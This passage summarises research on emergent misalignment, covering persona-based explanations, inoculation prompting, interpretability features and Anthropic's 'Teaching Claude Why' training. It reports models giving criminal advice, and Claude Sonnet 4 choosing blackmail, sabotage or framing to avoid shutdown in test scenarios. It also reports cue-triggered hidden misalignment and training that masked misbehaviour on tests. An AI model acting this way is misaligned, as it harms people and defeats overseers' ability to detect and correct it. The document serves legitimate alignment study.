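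Fine-tuning on bad advice, like fine-tuning on bad code, can make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write questions in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment whichever domain they came from, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

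Wang and colleagues tested whether the misalignment arose because the incorrect answers carried traces of malice from the model that wrote them. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment still appeared in many of the domains. They suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents, since a single score contains too little information to teach a whole pattern of malicious behaviour.

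Not all training on bad behaviour has this effect. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main misalignment test, although it did become more deceptive.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains emergent misalignment in terms of the characters that a network learns in pre-training. To predict the text of a novel, a speech or a forum thread, it helps to model the people in it, including their beliefs, goals and habits. A base model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In a chat, the network writes as one of them, the Assistant. On this account, post-training mainly refines the network's model of that character.

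Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, do not claim that the idea is original. Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text. In "Simulators", an essay from the same year, the pseudonymous writer Janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot's conversation as role play.

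The new part is a prediction about training. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and the response is evidence about what kind of character would write it. If $c$ is a possible character and the prompt alone does not favour any of them, then

$$p(c\mid x,y)=\frac{p(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,p(y\mid x,c')}$$

This is the same process as document inference, except that the model infers a kind of character instead of a kind of document. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning stores the result in the network, so it also applies to later prompts.

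Suppose that only three characters are possible, and that the base model's weights and the chances of insecure code are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Character | Weight before | Chance of insecure code, ordinary request | Weight after | Chance of insecure code, user asks for it | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 2% | 72.6% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 20.2% | 80% | 1.0% |
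| Following orders | 9% | 2% | 7.3% | 95% | 10.5% |

With the ordinary request, the malicious character scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, out of a total of 0.0248 for all three. One example therefore raises its weight about twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, because the other two would rarely write insecure code unasked. A malicious character also lies and gives harmful advice, so those behaviours become more likely too. When the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would probably write it, so the example is weak evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If anything, it shifts weight towards a character that follows orders.

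The arithmetic is only a rough guide to real training. A second example would raise the probability of the malicious character to 86% and a third to over 99%, so 6,000 would make it virtually certain. Yet the fine-tuned models still usually give harmless answers, which suggests that the examples do not count as independent evidence, perhaps because they are so alike. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a careless programmer who writes insecure code without meaning harm. How far the training shifts a model towards malice should depend on whether the mistakes look deliberate.

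### Inoculation prompting

If the request determines what a bad response implies, developers can change the request. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, and developers leave this instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, rather than learning to bully as they would if praised for real bullying.

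*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on the insecure-code dataset. In one version, the system message during training was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment in the usual tests. The account predicts this result, since a character that writes insecure code because the prompt told it to be evil need not be evil when the instruction is gone.

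### Personas in the hidden states

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active "features". Each feature has a direction, which researchers can add to the hidden states like a steering vector. The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's hidden states from pre-training text and got 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect data, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

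One of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Some of the o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

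Wang and colleagues selected the features for their effect on misalignment, so steering with them would be expected to work. The change in the toxic persona feature is stronger evidence, because it perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across all their training domains. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

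Christina Lu and others, in a study summarised by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in the hidden states, the "assistant axis", that separates the ordinary Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Steering models away from that extreme made them drift from their identity as an AI assistant. Some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, had the same effect to a lesser degree. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Post-training therefore appears to select a region that pre-training had already created.

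However, features that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it learns later. Marks and colleagues concede that this could make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is. A single villainous persona also does not explain the results. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any one feature.

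### Misalignment that depends on a cue

A model that looks aligned in the usual tests may still have learned to misbehave in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked the usual open questions, with and without a system message telling the model to give its answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

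| Model | Insecure code in the data | No system message | Python-string message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The system message contains nothing about security or harm and only makes the question look like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

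Later training on good data can hide the problem in the same way, though much less of it remains. Wang and colleagues had found that 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, cut their GPT-4o model's misalignment to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues trained their GPT-4o model on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding cue, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the cue, which a test without it would have missed.

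Models trained on the control data, in which users ask for insecure code, can still give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control and wrapped the test questions in a teacher's request like those in the training data. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the original finding largely holds for the model that Betley and colleagues used.

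Inoculated models have the same weakness. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" message, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless system messages such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These messages had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data presented Hitler's biography as GPT-4.1's own, and the inoculating message was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system message, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models hardly ever did. With the inoculating message, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

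That last result fits poorly with the persona account. If the network responds to what an instruction means, an instruction not to play a part should make that part less likely. The shared words seem to have mattered more than the meaning, as layout did in the formatting experiments. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas" that appear only with certain cues. This keeps the idea of characters but makes it harder to predict which one a prompt will bring out.

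### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of views on whether anything other than the Assistant pursues goals, which is the most important question for safety. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, training may have added a simple "router" that selects which character speaks.

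A router that selects which character a network simulates could deceive users without any character telling a lie. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is honest, so a search for signs of dishonesty in the character would find nothing.

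Some of the evidence counts against both extremes. Given a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. If the model had aims of its own, they would presumably have shown up there. But in another test, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

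The account is also hard to refute. When a model makes a mistake that no person would make, such as contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network simulating the character badly. That may be right, but almost any strange behaviour could be explained the same way. Marks and colleagues also think that much more post-training could teach goal-directed behaviour from scratch, but are unsure whether this would make the account less useful. They had not noticed it becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. However, Huang and Cai's sycophancy results suggest that knowing the base model may reveal little about how a particular assistant behaves.

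A simpler explanation for emergent misalignment may be that training finds a broad change more easily than a narrow one. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a "rank-1" adapter, the smallest possible set of added weights of the usual kind, is enough to produce the effect. The same paper cites work by Soligo and others that avoids the effect with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a narrow solution exists, though ordinary training apparently does not reach it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the hidden states in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions.

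A shared shift of this kind can happen without a persona. But the two explanations are compatible, since training could easily shift the model in the direction of a persona that pre-training had already built. Changing the pre-training text is a better way to test the persona account. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues did this, more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems led to a worse-behaved assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of good behaviour led to a better-behaved one.

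### Teaching reasons and character

If narrow training on bad behaviour can make a model behave worse in general, narrow training on good behaviour might make it behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to use this. The main test placed Claude in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took these harmful actions in 22% of cases.

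They first trained it on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well, then on versions with fuller ethical reasoning. In a third dataset, the dilemma belongs to the user, and the assistant only gives advice in a chat:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
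| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the best test-like data with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, although it was much less similar to the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like scenarios could suppress misbehaviour on the test without reducing it on held-out audits, which they consider risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

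The advice data worked mainly because of the final step in preparing it, not because of its topic. In that step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues think the responses have to teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour, but they can't fully explain why the method works.

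They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Together, the documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The persona account would predict this, because the stories change which characters the network treats as likely for an AI. It would also predict their finding that Claude behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a different name. The experiments used mostly small and medium-sized Claude models, and the company that trained the models also designed the tests.

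Training a model on invented documents can change how it responds on unrelated subjects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used such documents to give models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. When they trained the post-trained Qwen3-14B on these documents, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, though the documents had nothing to do with him. When they trained the base model instead and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model, the probability was 25%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on their documents, which may have avoided some of this damage.

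### Too much generalisation and too little

The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Ten months earlier, Lindsey and two others had set out the persona selection model. Lindsey's account differs from the one in *Teaching Claude Why* partly because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many rounds of trial, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

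In emergent misalignment, the effects of training spread too far, whereas Lindsey complains that they do not spread far enough. Both are failures of control, because training examples do not determine how broadly a model should apply what it learns from them. Responses with insecure code fit the rules "write insecure code for Python tasks", "do harm when the prompt looks like code" and "do harm". Examples of an AI refusing to blackmail an engineer fit both "don't blackmail engineers" and "act ethically". The developer has one rule in mind, but the training loss may be equally low under several.

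More generalisation is not always better, because a model that learns too broad a rule shows side effects, like the extra formality when a user asks only for a harder text. But a model that learns too narrow a rule behaves inconsistently, like one that can do a task under one prompt layout but not another. The penalty that keeps the effects of training on insecure code from spreading might also keep good lessons from generalising if developers applied it to all their training.

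### Choosing what spreads

Developers need a way to make a model generalise one property of its training data without generalising another. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Ordinary inoculation prompts use words that already have meanings, which may be why similar prompts can trigger the bad behaviour. A made-up word avoids this problem, but an inoculation works only if the model already associates it with something that explains the bad behaviour. The researchers therefore added a new token to the model's vocabulary and taught the model a meaning for it during mid-training.

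The researchers began with the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. They trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pre-training text. In these documents, the AI systems behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well otherwise. After training the model for general chat, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system message that placed it in quarantine mode. In some versions, the advice was also in German, in capital letters, in verse or in the style of Shakespeare. These styles represented the harmless properties that should spread.

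Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice on average 31.5 percentage points less often than a model without the special training. On six tests of broader misalignment, the rate was 20.25 points lower. The styles still carried over to some degree. A model that saw the same system message without having learned its meaning did not improve, so the benefit came from the mid-training documents, not the wording of the message.

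But much of the misalignment remained. With documents that covered several kinds of bad behaviour, the model still gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved 17% of the time on the broader tests. The results did not hold up reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no mid-training, reduced risky advice more, left about as little broad misalignment and let the styles transfer better. Prompts that resembled the fine-tuning messages also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the new token.
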